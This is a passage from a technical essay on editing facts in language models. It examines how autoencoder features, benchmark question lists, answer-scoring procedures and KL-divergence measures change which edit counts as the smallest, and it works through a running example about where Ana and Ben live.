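To check whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents. This second autoencoder had only 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The Einstein latent broke down into components for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the components, a language model picked the original latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared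 with 20 percent for guessing. The decomposition accounts for only 55 percent of the variation in the directions.

Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain why large autoencoders combine concepts. Suppose every object is red, green or blue, and is a circle, a square or a triangle. A small autoencoder may have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and needs two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one may have nine, one for each combination, and needs only one. Training penalises non-zero entries, so it favours the nine combined latents.

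The difference matters for an editor who wants to change as few latents as possible:

| Change to a blue square | Latents changed, out of six | Latents changed, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| becomes a red square | 2 | 2 |
| becomes a red circle | 4 | 2 |

If the model learns that the object is red, the smallest change with six latents keeps the belief that it is square. With nine latents, every object is the same distance from every other. A red square, a red circle and a red triangle are therefore equally close to the blue square, so the rule of smallest change gives no reason to keep the shape and becomes full-meet revision. Neither set of latents is independent, since an object can't stop being blue without becoming red or green.

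Even autoencoders of the same size learn partly different latents. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same states in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They then found the best one-to-one matching between the two sets of latents, once by the directions the latents read and once by the directions they write. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each, where 1 means identical. The two autoencoders shared 42 percent of their 32,768 latents for a layer of the small model Pythia 160M, and 30 percent of their 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B.

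Adding more autoencoders only slowly reduced the share of latents found in just one. With nine autoencoders, about 35 percent of the latents in each still appeared in none of the others. Many of these were interpretable, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way of dividing up the model's states, not a list of the features the model uses. Two editors with different autoencoders could therefore count different numbers of changes for the same edit to the same model.

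An autoencoder can rebuild states accurately without learning stable features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B on different amounts of data and compared them with one trained on 500 million tokens. An autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens rebuilt the states almost as well, but only 2 percent of its features closely matched those of the 500-million-token autoencoder. With 50 million tokens, 29 percent did.

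Ghosh and colleagues also prove that training on a random part of the data eventually yields the same features as training on all of it, assuming, among other things, that all the best possible autoencoders contain the same features apart from their order. This assumption is the uniqueness condition itself, so the theorem gives no reason to think that the condition holds.

### Facts from a database

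The triples that researchers use to state their edits come from outside the network. A triple such as (Ana, lives in, Rome) is either true or false, but it may not be independent of other triples. If Ana has only one home, making this triple true makes (Ana, lives in, Paris) false. We could treat her city as a single entry with many possible values, but a database that also lists her country would still need a second change, from France to Italy.

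A database's basic propositions are not unique, because its designer chose them. Another designer could have recorded which people live in the same city and derived Ben's address from Ana's.

Locate-then-edit methods often intervene at the subject's name, but this doesn't show that networks also organize facts by subject. A good place to change one answer need not be a place where the network stores one fact. The edit to Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, for example, only linked her name to a word.

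### What separately trained networks have in common

The argument that a network has its own vocabulary doesn't require every feature to be unique. If independent training runs consistently produce much the same structure, that structure presumably comes partly from the data or the world, and an editor would have a reason to respect it.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence for this view in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features and a different random start, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in about three quarters of the others. About 52 percent of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent.

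Gerasimov and colleagues removed both stable and unstable features, taking four times as many unstable ones because these were active less often. Removing the stable features damaged the rebuilt states and the model's predictions much more. The unstable features tended to respond to superficial things such as punctuation and word fragments.

The stability also depended on the language model's training. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 model with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared. Automatic descriptions of the features could still score well, so a convincing description is weak evidence that a feature is real.

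These results are more favourable than those of Paulo and Belrose, but the two studies used different models, and the newer one used a looser criterion for matching features. An older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features (0.3 percent), but it rebuilt the states less accurately, accounting for 83 percent of their variation instead of 89. Even after longer training, on 10 billion tokens, about 8 percent of the features were still unstable.

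Although individual unstable features differed between runs, together they occupied much the same region of the model's internal space, so they were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in an artificial example with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders nearly always recovered the other 80, but the features they found for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs, because each run divided the plane along different axes. Tichý's and Miller's weather vocabularies are related in a similar way.

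An editor could count only the stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues built new autoencoders from the features that reappeared most often, and after brief further training, these autoencoders rebuilt the states almost as well as ordinary ones. But the features are stable only across random starts, with the autoencoder's size and type held fixed. When Leask and colleagues changed the size, they found that features split, combined and appeared for the first time.

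All these autoencoders describe the same language model. Evidence that different models converge is more relevant to the claim that the world itself imposes a vocabulary. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Lan and colleagues, who found that the spaces occupied by features are similar across language models. Other researchers have attached the later layers of one network to the earlier layers of another. If the combined network still performs well, the two must represent much the same information. Such tests generally need a transformation that converts one network's states into the other's, so they can show that two networks draw the same distinctions, but not that they share a set of basic ones. Language models also learn from overlapping text, so they might agree because people tend to describe the world in similar ways.

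*Linear probes* might allow a network to favour one vocabulary over another. A linear probe answers a yes-or-no question by checking which side of a flat boundary the network's state is on. Leask and colleagues mention one study that used such probes to read places and dates from the states of language models, and another that found that a network trained to predict moves in Othello represents the state of the board. Rotating or stretching the space moves the boundary with the states, so a probe's result doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

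Suppose a network's states for the four combinations of Ana's and Ben's addresses lie at the corners of a flat square, with her address varying along one side and his along the other. A straight line can separate the states in which Ben lives in Paris from those in which he lives in Rome, but none can separate the states in which the two share a city from the others, because the shared-city states lie at opposite corners. This arrangement would favour the addresses over "they live in the same city" for much the same reason that Gärdenfors's test favoured "rainy" over "minnesotan", except that here the space would come from the network.

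The four states need not lie in a plane, however. If they form the corners of a tetrahedron, a flat boundary can separate any two of them from the other two, and probes can read all three statements. A space with more than a thousand dimensions has ample room for this. Researchers would have to test each model and each group of facts to find out how the states are arranged. A probe also tests only the statements someone has thought of.

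Nobody seems likely to list all of a large model's basic units soon. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to solving practical problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but it now prioritizes safety research that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

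According to Lindsey, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while tools that translate its internal activity into text are making progress. An editor could learn a good deal from such a tool about what a model represents. But the tool might describe the same state as Ben living in Paris or as Ben living in the same city as Ana, so an editor who counted its statements would be relying on the tool's wording.

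## Counting changed facts

Researchers who test an edit usually write a list of questions and see which answers change. The *fact count* is the number of statements on a fixed list whose answers change after the edit. For a list L, an original model f and an edited model f⁺, it is

C(L) = the number of questions q in L for which f⁺(q) ≠ f(q)

Benchmarks usually report the share of answers that stay the same, called *locality* or *specificity*, and separately score a second list of questions whose answers should change. The meanings of these terms vary between papers, and *MuEdit* (2026) uses "specificity" for success on the edited fact itself.

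### Ana and Ben on a list

Suppose the list contains "Ana lives in Paris", "Ben lives in Paris" and "they live in the same city". The model accepts all three, and the edit moves Ana to Rome. If Ben stays in Paris, the first and third facts change. If he moves to Rome, the first and second change. Each outcome changes two facts, so counting them doesn't show which change is smaller.

One more statement is enough to break the tie:

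| List | Changes if Ben stays | Changes if Ben moves |
|---|---|---|
| the two addresses and "same city" | 2 | 2 |
| the same three and "Ben lives in France" | 2 | 3 |
| the same three and "they live in the same country" | 3 | 2 |
| all five statements | 3 | 3 |

Like the mayor and the metro under Dalal's rule, the added statements follow from others on the list, but they still determine which edit counts as smaller. If k added statements change exactly when Ben's address does, and m change exactly when "same city" does, then keeping him in Paris changes 1 + m facts and moving him changes 1 + k. Whoever writes the list can therefore make either edit the smaller one by adding paraphrases of Ben's address or of "same city".

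Percentages make the difference harder to see. If we add 96 facts about rivers and chemical elements to the list with "Ben lives in France", the two outcomes score 98 and 97 percent.

### How benchmarks choose their lists

An early standard test, zsRE, pairs each edit with one unrelated fact from a very large pool. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), the paper that introduced ROME, found that the test hardly detects damage. GPT-2 XL scored 24.2 percent on the unrelated facts before editing, and between 23.2 and 24.9 percent after editing with each of seven methods. Edits are most likely to damage facts about closely related subjects, which a random draw rarely includes.

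The same paper therefore introduced CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false facts to edit in, with ten "neighbourhood" prompts for each. A neighbour is another subject for which the old answer is true. If the edit changes Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the prompts are about other physicists. The model passes a prompt if it still gives the old answer a higher probability than the new one. Ordinary fine-tuning had lowered GPT-2 XL's score on zsRE by only one point, but it lowered the model's score on the neighbours from 78.1 to 40.4 percent.

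Ben is exactly this kind of neighbour, so CounterFact would count his move as damage.

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, put a sentence stating the edit in front of each neighbourhood prompt. On GPT-J, the score for MEMIT, which extends ROME to several layers, fell from 82 to 40 percent. The score for fine-tuning with a limit on how far the weights could move fell less, from 79 to 54. The unedited model's score also fell, from 83 to 63, so some of the drop came from the new prompts. But the ranking of the three editing methods changed too, with MEMIT scoring best on the original prompts and the limited fine-tuning scoring best on the new ones.

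CounterFact has no list of further facts that should change with the edit. RippleEdits, which Cohen and colleagues published in 2024, added one. It has six criteria:

- *Logical generalization* covers facts that follow from the meaning of the relation. If Ana turns out to be Ben's sister, Ben is her brother.
- *Compositionality I* continues from the new answer, for example to the country of the city where Ana now lives.
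- *Compositionality II* reaches the edited fact through another person, for example by asking where Ben's manager lives when Ana is his manager.
- *Subject aliasing* asks for the new fact under another of Ana's names.
- *Preservation* concerns relations with several correct answers. Learning that Ana speaks Italian should not erase her French.
- *Relation specificity* checks her other properties, such as her date of birth.

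Later benchmarks are larger and combine more of these tests. *UniEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has 311,000 entries from 25 fields of knowledge, built from the database Wikidata. Each entry has an edit, a question whose answer should reflect it and a question whose answer should stay the same.

The results still depend heavily on the list. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, built new lists for the edits in RippleEdits, using logical rules to find the facts that should change. Averaged over five methods on GPT-J, 62.5 percent of those facts changed correctly, but the edits also disturbed 64.7 percent of the facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit disturbed the most, at 71.2 percent. But *SUIT* (2025) reports a perfect score for AlphaEdit on RippleEdits' own preservation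 criterion. The two results don't contradict each other, because they concern different facts and score them differently, but either one alone would give a very misleading picture of AlphaEdit.

The average score also depends on the list's balance of near and distant facts. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) studied unlearning, which removes a whole topic from a model instead of changing one fact. It used 352,961 multiple-choice questions at varying distances from 584 biology topics. With all eight methods, accuracy fell most near the removed topic and less further away. If edits behave the same way, adding more distant questions can raise the average score without any improvement in the edit.

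It may not be obvious which facts are near the edited one. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) distinguishes side effects on facts about the same person or thing from those on seemingly unrelated facts with similar internal representations. Lists compiled by matching names often miss the second kind.

Even on the same benchmark, two editing methods may be scored on different questions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which concerns models that write by filling in masked words, follows RippleEdits in scoring side effects only for edits that succeeded, so the questions depend on which edits succeed under each method. The paper compared logical generalization with and without a proposed correction to the editing method, using only the edits that succeeded both ways. This left nine edits for one model and eight for the other, and the correction made no difference to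 the score. The subsets differed for the remaining criteria, and the paper draws no stronger conclusion.

### Reading off the answers

Two researchers with the same list of facts and the same edited model can still get different counts, because a language model produces probabilities and researchers can turn them into answers in different ways.

Researchers also have to decide what to compare the answers with. Chen and colleagues define locality as agreement with the model's own earlier answers, so an unedited model scores 100 percent. The formula in *MuEdit* instead uses a recorded answer that the model should still give. In their 2026 paper on edit locality, Liu and colleagues checked 2,000 of zsRE's supposedly unrelated questions and found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers agreed with the recorded ones in only about 33 percent of cases. If a model didn't give the recorded answer before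 an edit, a mismatch afterward doesn't show that the edit removed knowledge.

They also used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits from a version of CounterFact. When they required the exact recorded answer, the unedited model scored 21.3 percent and the edited one 23.4, so editing appeared to improve the preservation of knowledge. When they checked only whether the old answer was still more probable than the new one, the unedited model scored 89.3 percent and the edited one 87.7. The exact test is too strict because it rejects "MIT" when the recorded answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Comparing probabilities is too lenient, since it misses any change that leaves the old answer more probable than the new one.

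These problems affect which methods look best. Liu and colleagues ranked ten methods on both datasets and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. τ was 0.98 for success on the edited facts but averaged 0.10 for locality scores based on recorded answers.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* examines how tests obtain a model's answers. Earlier tests gave the model no instructions beyond the question, fed it the correct preceding tokens as it answered, cut off the answer at the length of the correct one, and gave credit for partial matches. Each choice raised the scores, and cutting off the answer had an especially large effect. With one type of fine-tuning, the edited Llama-3-8b got every new fact right when its answers were cut off, but only 20.2 percent when it could stop by itself. For ROME, the score fell from 95.4 percent to 47.8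 percent. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", which looks correct if it is cut off after two words.

The choice of procedure also changes the measured side effects. After 1,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8b with a method called WISE, locality was 74.3 percent under the older procedure and 10.4 percent under the realistic one. GRACE, which stores edits outside the original weights, scored 100 percent under both, but under the realistic procedure the model got only 2.2 percent of the new answers right. Some papers now report both readings of locality, including *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026).

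The number of facts that count as changed can also depend on the form of the question. In their 2025 study of shortcuts, Liu and colleagues tested three editing methods on CounterFact edits. The edited models gave the new answer to 84 to 87.5 percent of direct questions, but when asked to check a statement of the fact, they were right only 27 to 31 percent of the time.

### Attempts to repair the count

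We could remove the effect of repetition by deleting statements that follow from the others. Any two of the three original statements determine the third, so we would have to choose which one to delete. The three choices give the same three vocabularies as under Dalal's rule, and the same three results for Ben.

We could instead count every possible statement about the two addresses, without selecting among them. A statement can be true or false in each of the four worlds, so there are 16 non-equivalent statements. A statement distinguishes two worlds if it is true in one and false in the other. There are two ways to do this and four ways to assign truth values to the other two worlds, so exactly eight statements distinguish any pair. Either outcome for Ben therefore changes eight facts. All worlds are equally far apart, so choosing the smallest change amounts to full-meet revision.

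Weighting the facts can correct for repetition without deleting any of them. "Ben lives in Paris" and "Ben lives in France" might count as one fact together, as might "same city" and "same country". This brings back the original tie. Breaking it requires deciding whether Ben's address matters more than his sharing a city with Ana, which the count was supposed to settle.

Published benchmarks face the same choice when they combine scores. *SUIT* reports these results, in percent, for 100 edits from RippleEdits:

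| Criterion | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 21.0 | 25.7 |
| Compositionality I | 48.2 | 49.7 |
| Compositionality II | 0 | 0 |
| Subject aliasing | 100 | 100 |
| Preservation | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | 59.7 | 50.0 |

AlphaEdit leads SUIT by 54.8 to 54.2 if all six criteria count equally, but SUIT leads by 50.2 to 50.0 if logical generalization counts double. These differences are too small to justify preferring either method, and the order changes easily with the weighting.

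Weights make a much larger difference in Chen and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1. GRACE kept 99.97 percent of the answers that should stay the same, but scored 51.9 percent on the questions that should reflect the edit, almost exactly the same as the unedited model. SERAC, which redirects relevant questions to a second model, scored 84.3 percent and 83.7 percent on the same two measures. GRACE is clearly better if only unwanted changes are counted, but it leaves nearly all the consequences of the edit undone.

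Perhaps we should count only facts unrelated to the edit. Chen and colleagues have an exact rule for identifying them. They represent each question as a chain of database triples. The answer should reflect the edit if the chain contains the whole edited triple. Otherwise it should stay the same, even if the chain contains part of that triple.

The rule depends on which triples the database contains. Suppose it stores (Ana, lives in, Paris) and (Ben, lives in, Paris), and an edit changes Ana's city to Rome. A question about Ben's city uses only his own triple, so the answer must stay the same. If the database instead stores (Ben, lives in the same city as, Ana), we have to find Ben's city through Ana's. That chain contains the whole edited triple, so the answer should now be Rome. The rule is clear and easy to automate, but it makes the answer about Ben depend on how somebody recorded his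 address.

Human judgment would not necessarily do better. Hase and colleagues imagine telling a model that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate. That should affect the probability the model assigns to the species being venomous, but nobody can say with confidence by how much. Most people don't know, and experts may reasonably disagree. If the experts form two camps, an average of their estimates may represent neither.

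### Edges in a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph represents people and things as points and the facts that connect them as labelled edges. In *ThinkEval*, Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2025) use such graphs to check whether an old fact can still be inferred from other facts after an edit. They build each graph from the model's own step-by-step answers, and people then remove errors and add missing facts.

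The main example uses AlphaEdit to change Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When asked directly, the edited model outputs Ilvermorny. But its outputs still place Harry in Gryffindor and Gryffindor in Hogwarts, which together imply the old answer. Of 100 such paths from Harry to Hogwarts, 80 remained active.

The number of paths depends on how far the researchers extend the graph. Baser and colleagues extended this one until it had 100 paths. Several paths can share an edge, so one surviving fact can keep many paths active, just as one change in Ben's address can change the answers to many redundant questions.

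Their main score gives more weight to short paths. It multiplies the probabilities of the original answers along a path and compares the product after the edit with the product before:

retention = (p′₁ × p′₂ × … × p′ₙ) / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)

It then averages the retention over all paths, weighting a path of n steps by 1/√n, so a four-step path counts half as much as a one-step path. Giving short paths more weight is reasonable because short inferences are easier to make, but other functions of n would also do this and could give a different average.

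A second score, preservation, measures how well other facts in the graph survive, leaving out edges that start from the subject of the edit. If the edit is about Harry, the score ignores the loss of "Harry belongs to Gryffindor" but counts the loss of "Gryffindor belongs to Hogwarts". If the graph instead stored Harry's membership as "Gryffindor has the member Harry", the edge would start from Gryffindor, and losing the same fact would count as damage.

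### Stating the beliefs in advance

Some of these difficulties arise because nobody knows exactly what a model believed before an edit. Researchers can avoid this by stating the beliefs in a prompt, adding new information and asking the model what still holds. This test doesn't change any weights, so it examines how the model reasons about a revision rather than how well an editing method works.

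*AGM-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark, takes this approach. It tests seven language models on 2,400 artificial scenarios based on the AGM postulates and on Darwiche and Pearl's postulates for repeated revision. All seven models usually accepted the new information and stayed consistent, but systematically failed the tests of minimal change and of keeping unrelated beliefs. When information arrived repeatedly, they kept beliefs that had been withdrawn and dropped beliefs that the new information did not affect. Models trained for reasoning, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better on a single revision but got worse faster over several revisions. Both date from early 2025, so the result may not hold for current models.

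Dropping a belief is a mistake, whatever vocabulary the beliefs are stated in, if the new information is compatible with everything in the prompt. When the new information conflicts with the prompt, the AGM postulates no longer protect unrelated beliefs, so a test needs another way to decide which beliefs are affected. Suppose a scenario states that Ben lives in Paris and that he and Ana live in the same city, then adds that Ana lives in Rome. The model has to drop at least one of the first two beliefs, so a scorer who counts both as unaffected will find a mistake whatever the model does.

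### Lists with a declared purpose

Fact counts can still be useful. A hospital that edits a drug's recommended dose into a model can list the other doses and warnings its doctors rely on, and count how many change. If the list has ten questions about a common drug and one about a rare drug, the common drug counts for more, and the hospital has a reason to weight it that way. Friedman and Halpern argue that ontology, roughly what the beliefs are about and where the information comes from, must be central to any discussion of belief revision. If the hospital states which facts it counts, readers can at least see part of the ontology it chose.

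Different purposes can also justify different editing methods. On Llama-3-8B, Baser and colleagues found that ROME reduced indirect recovery of the old facts to 0.134, but its score for preserving other facts was only 0.685. AlphaEdit scored 0.509 for recovery and 0.890 for preservation. Someone removing private information might accept ROME's damage to other facts, whereas a publisher correcting a date would probably prefer AlphaEdit.

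The declaration has to include the weights and the method of reading answers, since either can change the result. It should also be made before the edit, because an editor who chooses the list of questions afterwards can leave out any that went wrong. An editor who optimizes the edit for the listed questions needs other questions to test it.

Someone's purpose in making an edit is not evidence of what follows from it. If a delivery company knows that Ben moved with Ana, it should list his address among the facts that ought to change.

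## Measuring change in the model's output probabilities

A fact count misses any change that leaves the most probable answer in place. If a model's probability that Ben lives in Paris falls from 0.92 to 0.55, the model still answers "Paris" and the count stays at zero. *Output divergence* measures how far the model's probabilities over its outputs have moved, so it includes such shifts. The usual measure is KL divergence. It gives the same result in every vocabulary when applied to probabilities over worlds, but a language model assigns probabilities to strings of text instead.

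### Moving to the closest distribution

*KL divergence*, or relative entropy, is the standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If P gives the old probabilities of the worlds and Q the new ones, then

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(w) ln (Q(w) / P(w))

where the sum runs over all worlds w. The result is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The corresponding rule for edits considers every distribution in which the new fact holds and moves to the one with the smallest divergence from the old distribution.

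Suppose the probabilities for Ana and Ben before the edit are those in the middle column:

| World | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| both in Paris | 0.90 | 0 |
| only Ana in Paris | 0.02 | 0 |
| only Ben in Paris | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| both in Rome | 0.06 | 0.75 |

The edit makes it certain that Ana lives in Rome, so all the probability must go to the last two worlds. The rule divides it in the proportion 0.02 to 0.06, which puts Ben in Rome with probability 0.75. The size of this change is 0.25 ln(0.25/0.02) + 0.75 ln(0.75/0.06), or 2.53 nats. The change would be larger if the edit also made Ben's city certain, at 3.91 nats if he stays in Paris and 2.81 if he moves.

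For a new fact that is certain, the rule always amounts to conditioning. Let A be the new fact. For any distribution Q that gives A probability 1,

KL(Q‖P) = −ln P(A) + KL(Q‖P(· | A))

The first term depends only on how improbable the fact was before the edit, so the choice of Q can't affect it. The second term is zero only if Q is the old distribution conditioned on A.

Describing the worlds by "Ana in Paris" and "same city" doesn't change their probabilities, so the sum is the same and Ben still moves with probability 0.75. Adding the mayor and the metro to the list of basic propositions reversed Dalal's count, but it makes no difference here because there are still four possible worlds with the same probabilities.

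### The dependence moves into the prior

Halpern and Koller showed that when the premises are plain facts, representation-independent inference yields little beyond what those facts logically entail. The KL rule avoids this limitation because it starts from a *prior*, the distribution before the update. The prior plays the same role as the ranking of worlds in the rules Chandler and Booth studied.

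Halpern and Koller say that two priors *correspond* if they give each statement in one description the same probability as its counterpart in the other. Their Theorem 6.7 shows that if two priors correspond and we update both on matching information by minimizing KL divergence, the results correspond too. The information can be anything about probabilities, as well as facts known with certainty. Theorem 6.9 covers procedures that choose a set of priors for each description and then update in this way. Such a procedure gives matching conclusions under a translation between two descriptions if and only if the sets of priors it chooses for them correspond.

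So the update does not make the result depend on the vocabulary, but the choice of prior may. Maximum entropy is the KL rule with a uniform prior. It gave "colourful" a probability of 1/2 in one description and 7/8 in another because a uniform distribution over two worlds does not correspond to a uniform distribution over eight.

People who fill in a prior by assuming independence have the same problem. Suppose an editor knows only that Ana and Ben each live in Paris with probability 0.92 and that they share a city with probability 0.96. She treats her two basic propositions as independent and then conditions on Ana's move:

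| Prior | Probability that Ben is in Rome after the edit |
|---|---|
| the two addresses are independent | 0.08 |
| Ana's address and "same city" are independent | 0.96 |
| the four probabilities in the first table | 0.75 |

All three priors assign probability 0.92 to Ana living in Paris, and all three use the same update. The results differ because the priors connect the two addresses in different ways.

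A procedure that gives equivalent results under every translation has to start from every prior that gives no undecided statement a probability of 0 or 1, and essentially nothing about Ben then follows. A less drastic choice is the set of all priors that make separate groups of propositions independent. This set supports the ordinary assumption that unconnected facts are independent, and it stays the same under any translation that redescribes each group separately or reorders the groups. If Ana's and Ben's addresses are in separate groups, replacing Ben's address with "same city" mixes the groups, so the set is not guaranteed to stay the same under that translation.

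### Squared differences over a list of credences

Probabilities alone do not free a measure from the vocabulary. An editor could list some statements, look at the model's *credence* (degree of belief) in each, and add up the squared changes. Let x be the probability after the edit that Ben lives in Rome. Because Ana is now in Rome, x is also the probability that they share a city. The smallest change then depends on the list:

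| Statements on the list | Sum of squared changes | Best x |
|---|---|---|
| "Ana in Paris", "Ben in Paris" | 0.92² + (x − 0.08)² | 0.08 |
| "Ana in Paris", "same city" | 0.92² + (x − 0.96)² | 0.96 |
| all three | 0.92² + (x − 0.08)² + (x − 0.96)² | 0.52 |

Fitelson (2011), in *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, found a related reversal in an argument about rational belief. James Joyce had argued that credences should obey the laws of probability because, for any credences that break those laws, some credences that obey them are closer to the truth however things turn out. In Fitelson's example, someone gives a statement a credence of 1/2 and its negation 1/4. If truth counts as 1 and falsehood as 0, credences of 5/8 and 3/8 have a smaller total squared error whether the statement is true or false.

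Fitelson then defines two new quantities from the old ones, and the old ones can equally be defined from the new. For the new quantities, the unlawful credences are 9/16 and 3/16, and the lawful ones are 3/4 and 1/4. The true values are 7/16 and 9/16 if the statement is false, and 9/16 and 7/16 if it is true. The unlawful credences now have the smaller squared error in both cases.

*What Language Dependence Problem?* (2022), a reply on Joyce's behalf, objects that this reversal relies on nonlinear transformations of credences, which Joyce's theory, read charitably, would not allow. Fitelson had already noted that no simple linear translation would work, and suggested that Joyce might respond by explaining more precisely what it means to estimate a truth value. The objection seems fair against Fitelson's new quantities, which aren't recognizable as degrees of belief in anything. It doesn't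 apply to Ana and Ben, because every number in that table is an ordinary credence in an ordinary statement.

We could instead minimize the sum of the squared changes in the worlds' probabilities. With the four worlds for Ana and Ben, this adds 0.46 to each world that survives the edit, so Ben's probability of being in Rome is again 0.52. The result no longer depends on which two statements are basic, but it depends on how finely we divide the worlds. If we split "both in Rome" into two equally probable worlds, according to whether they live in the same district, the rule adds about 0.31 to each of three worlds and Ben's probability rises to 0.67, whereas the KL rule gives 0.75 with or without the split.

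Benjamin Levinstein pointed out a stranger consequence, which Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019) describe in *Learning From Conditionals*. Someone is almost sure that a hidden car is red and, independently, that ghosts do not exist. She glimpses the car and becomes confident that it isn't red. If she updates by minimizing squared differences over worlds, her credence in ghosts rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1/2.

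### Prompts instead of worlds

A trained language model already assigns probabilities to the strings that could follow a prompt, but these don't necessarily provide a prior over the four worlds. The model assigns some probability to "Rome" after "Ben lives in" and some to "yes" after "Do Ana and Ben live in the same city?", and no mechanism forces the two to fit a single distribution. Hase and colleagues add that a model can also express uncertainty in words such as "probably", so it is unclear whether an edit should adjust the string probabilities or the uncertainty expressed in words.

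Researchers therefore compute a divergence for each prompt and take an average:

D = Σ ρ(x) × KL(p(· | x) ‖ p⁺(· | x))

Here p(· | x) and p⁺(· | x) are the model's output probabilities for prompt x before and after the edit. The *prompt distribution* ρ weights each prompt. Most editing studies put the old probabilities first, as here.

Consider two edited models that both place Ana in Rome. In one, Ben stays in Paris with probability 0.92, so the probability that they share a city falls from 0.96 to 0.08. In the other, they still share a city with probability 0.96, so the probability that Ben lives in Paris falls from 0.92 to 0.04. The first model changes only its answer to the question about sharing a city, with a divergence of 2.26 nats. The second changes only its answer to "Ben lives in", with a divergence of 2.69. The prompt about Ana's own city adds the same amount to both, so we can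 leave it out. The averages are:

| Weight on "Ben lives in" | Weight on "same city?" | Ben stays | Ben moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 2.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.13 | 1.34 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.81 | 0.54 |

With most of the weight on Ben's address, the model that keeps him in Paris has changed less. With most of it on the other question, the model that moves him has changed less. An editor who can set x, the probability of Ben's move, to any value gets the smallest average at

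x = 0.08 w + 0.96 (1 − w)

where w is the weight on "Ben lives in". Conditioning on the four worlds gave 0.75, but the average has its minimum there only if w happens to be about 0.24.

A single prompt could ask for both addresses. Its four completions would match the four worlds, and the divergence on that prompt would behave like the divergence between worlds. The model might still answer other prompts differently, and an editor who relies on this prompt alone gives the others no weight.

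Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found such a reversal with real editing methods. When they stated the edit before each of CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, the ranking by KL divergence changed, as the ranking by correct answers had. For GPT-J the divergences, in millionths, were:

| Editing method | Original prompts | With the edit stated first |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.92 | 9.9 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 3.2 | 5.2 |
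| ROME | 3.5 | 18 |

MEMIT disturbed the original prompts least, but the limited fine-tuning disturbed the longer ones least.

One could take the prompt distribution from the questions people ask. This is a sensible standard for a company with millions of users, but it gives a famous person's address far more weight than Ben's. The distribution also changes whenever the users change.

### Paraphrase and wording

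As with a fact count, a fact gets more weight when more prompts paraphrase it. If nine of ten equally weighted prompts are about which city Ben lives in and one is about whether he and Ana share a city, Ben's city has a weight of 0.9.

Even among prompts about unrelated facts, wording may affect how far an edit shifts a model's outputs. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore measures this shift separately for prompts with similar wording and prompts without it. A single average would hide any difference between the two groups.

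The measured divergence also depends on wording. Suppose that after "Ben lives in" a model continues with "Paris" with probability 0.9 and "the French capital" with probability 0.1, and that an edit swaps the two probabilities. The divergence is 1.76 nats, although both answers name the same city. If we first add up the probabilities of answers with the same meaning, the divergence is zero. But then someone must decide which answers mean the same thing, and "Paris" and "France" are equivalent only for some purposes.

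Researchers make the opposite error when they look only at the next token. An edit that moves someone from San Francisco to San Diego could leave the probability of "San" unchanged, so the measured divergence would be zero. Liu and colleagues compare the probabilities of the first token after the question, and acknowledge that this leaves out later parts of the answer and other valid ways to continue. But their method avoids a weakness of tests that supply part of the recorded answer, because a model that has just received "Massachusetts" will probably continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

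### The two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric. KL(Q‖P) weights the logarithms by the new probabilities, and KL(P‖Q) by the old ones. The KL rule for worlds used KL(Q‖P), while the average over prompts used KL(P‖Q). In the example of the two edited models, using KL(Q‖P) for the average swaps the figures 2.26 and 2.69. With equal weights on the two prompts, the model that moves Ben then has the smaller average, instead of the model that keeps him in Paris.

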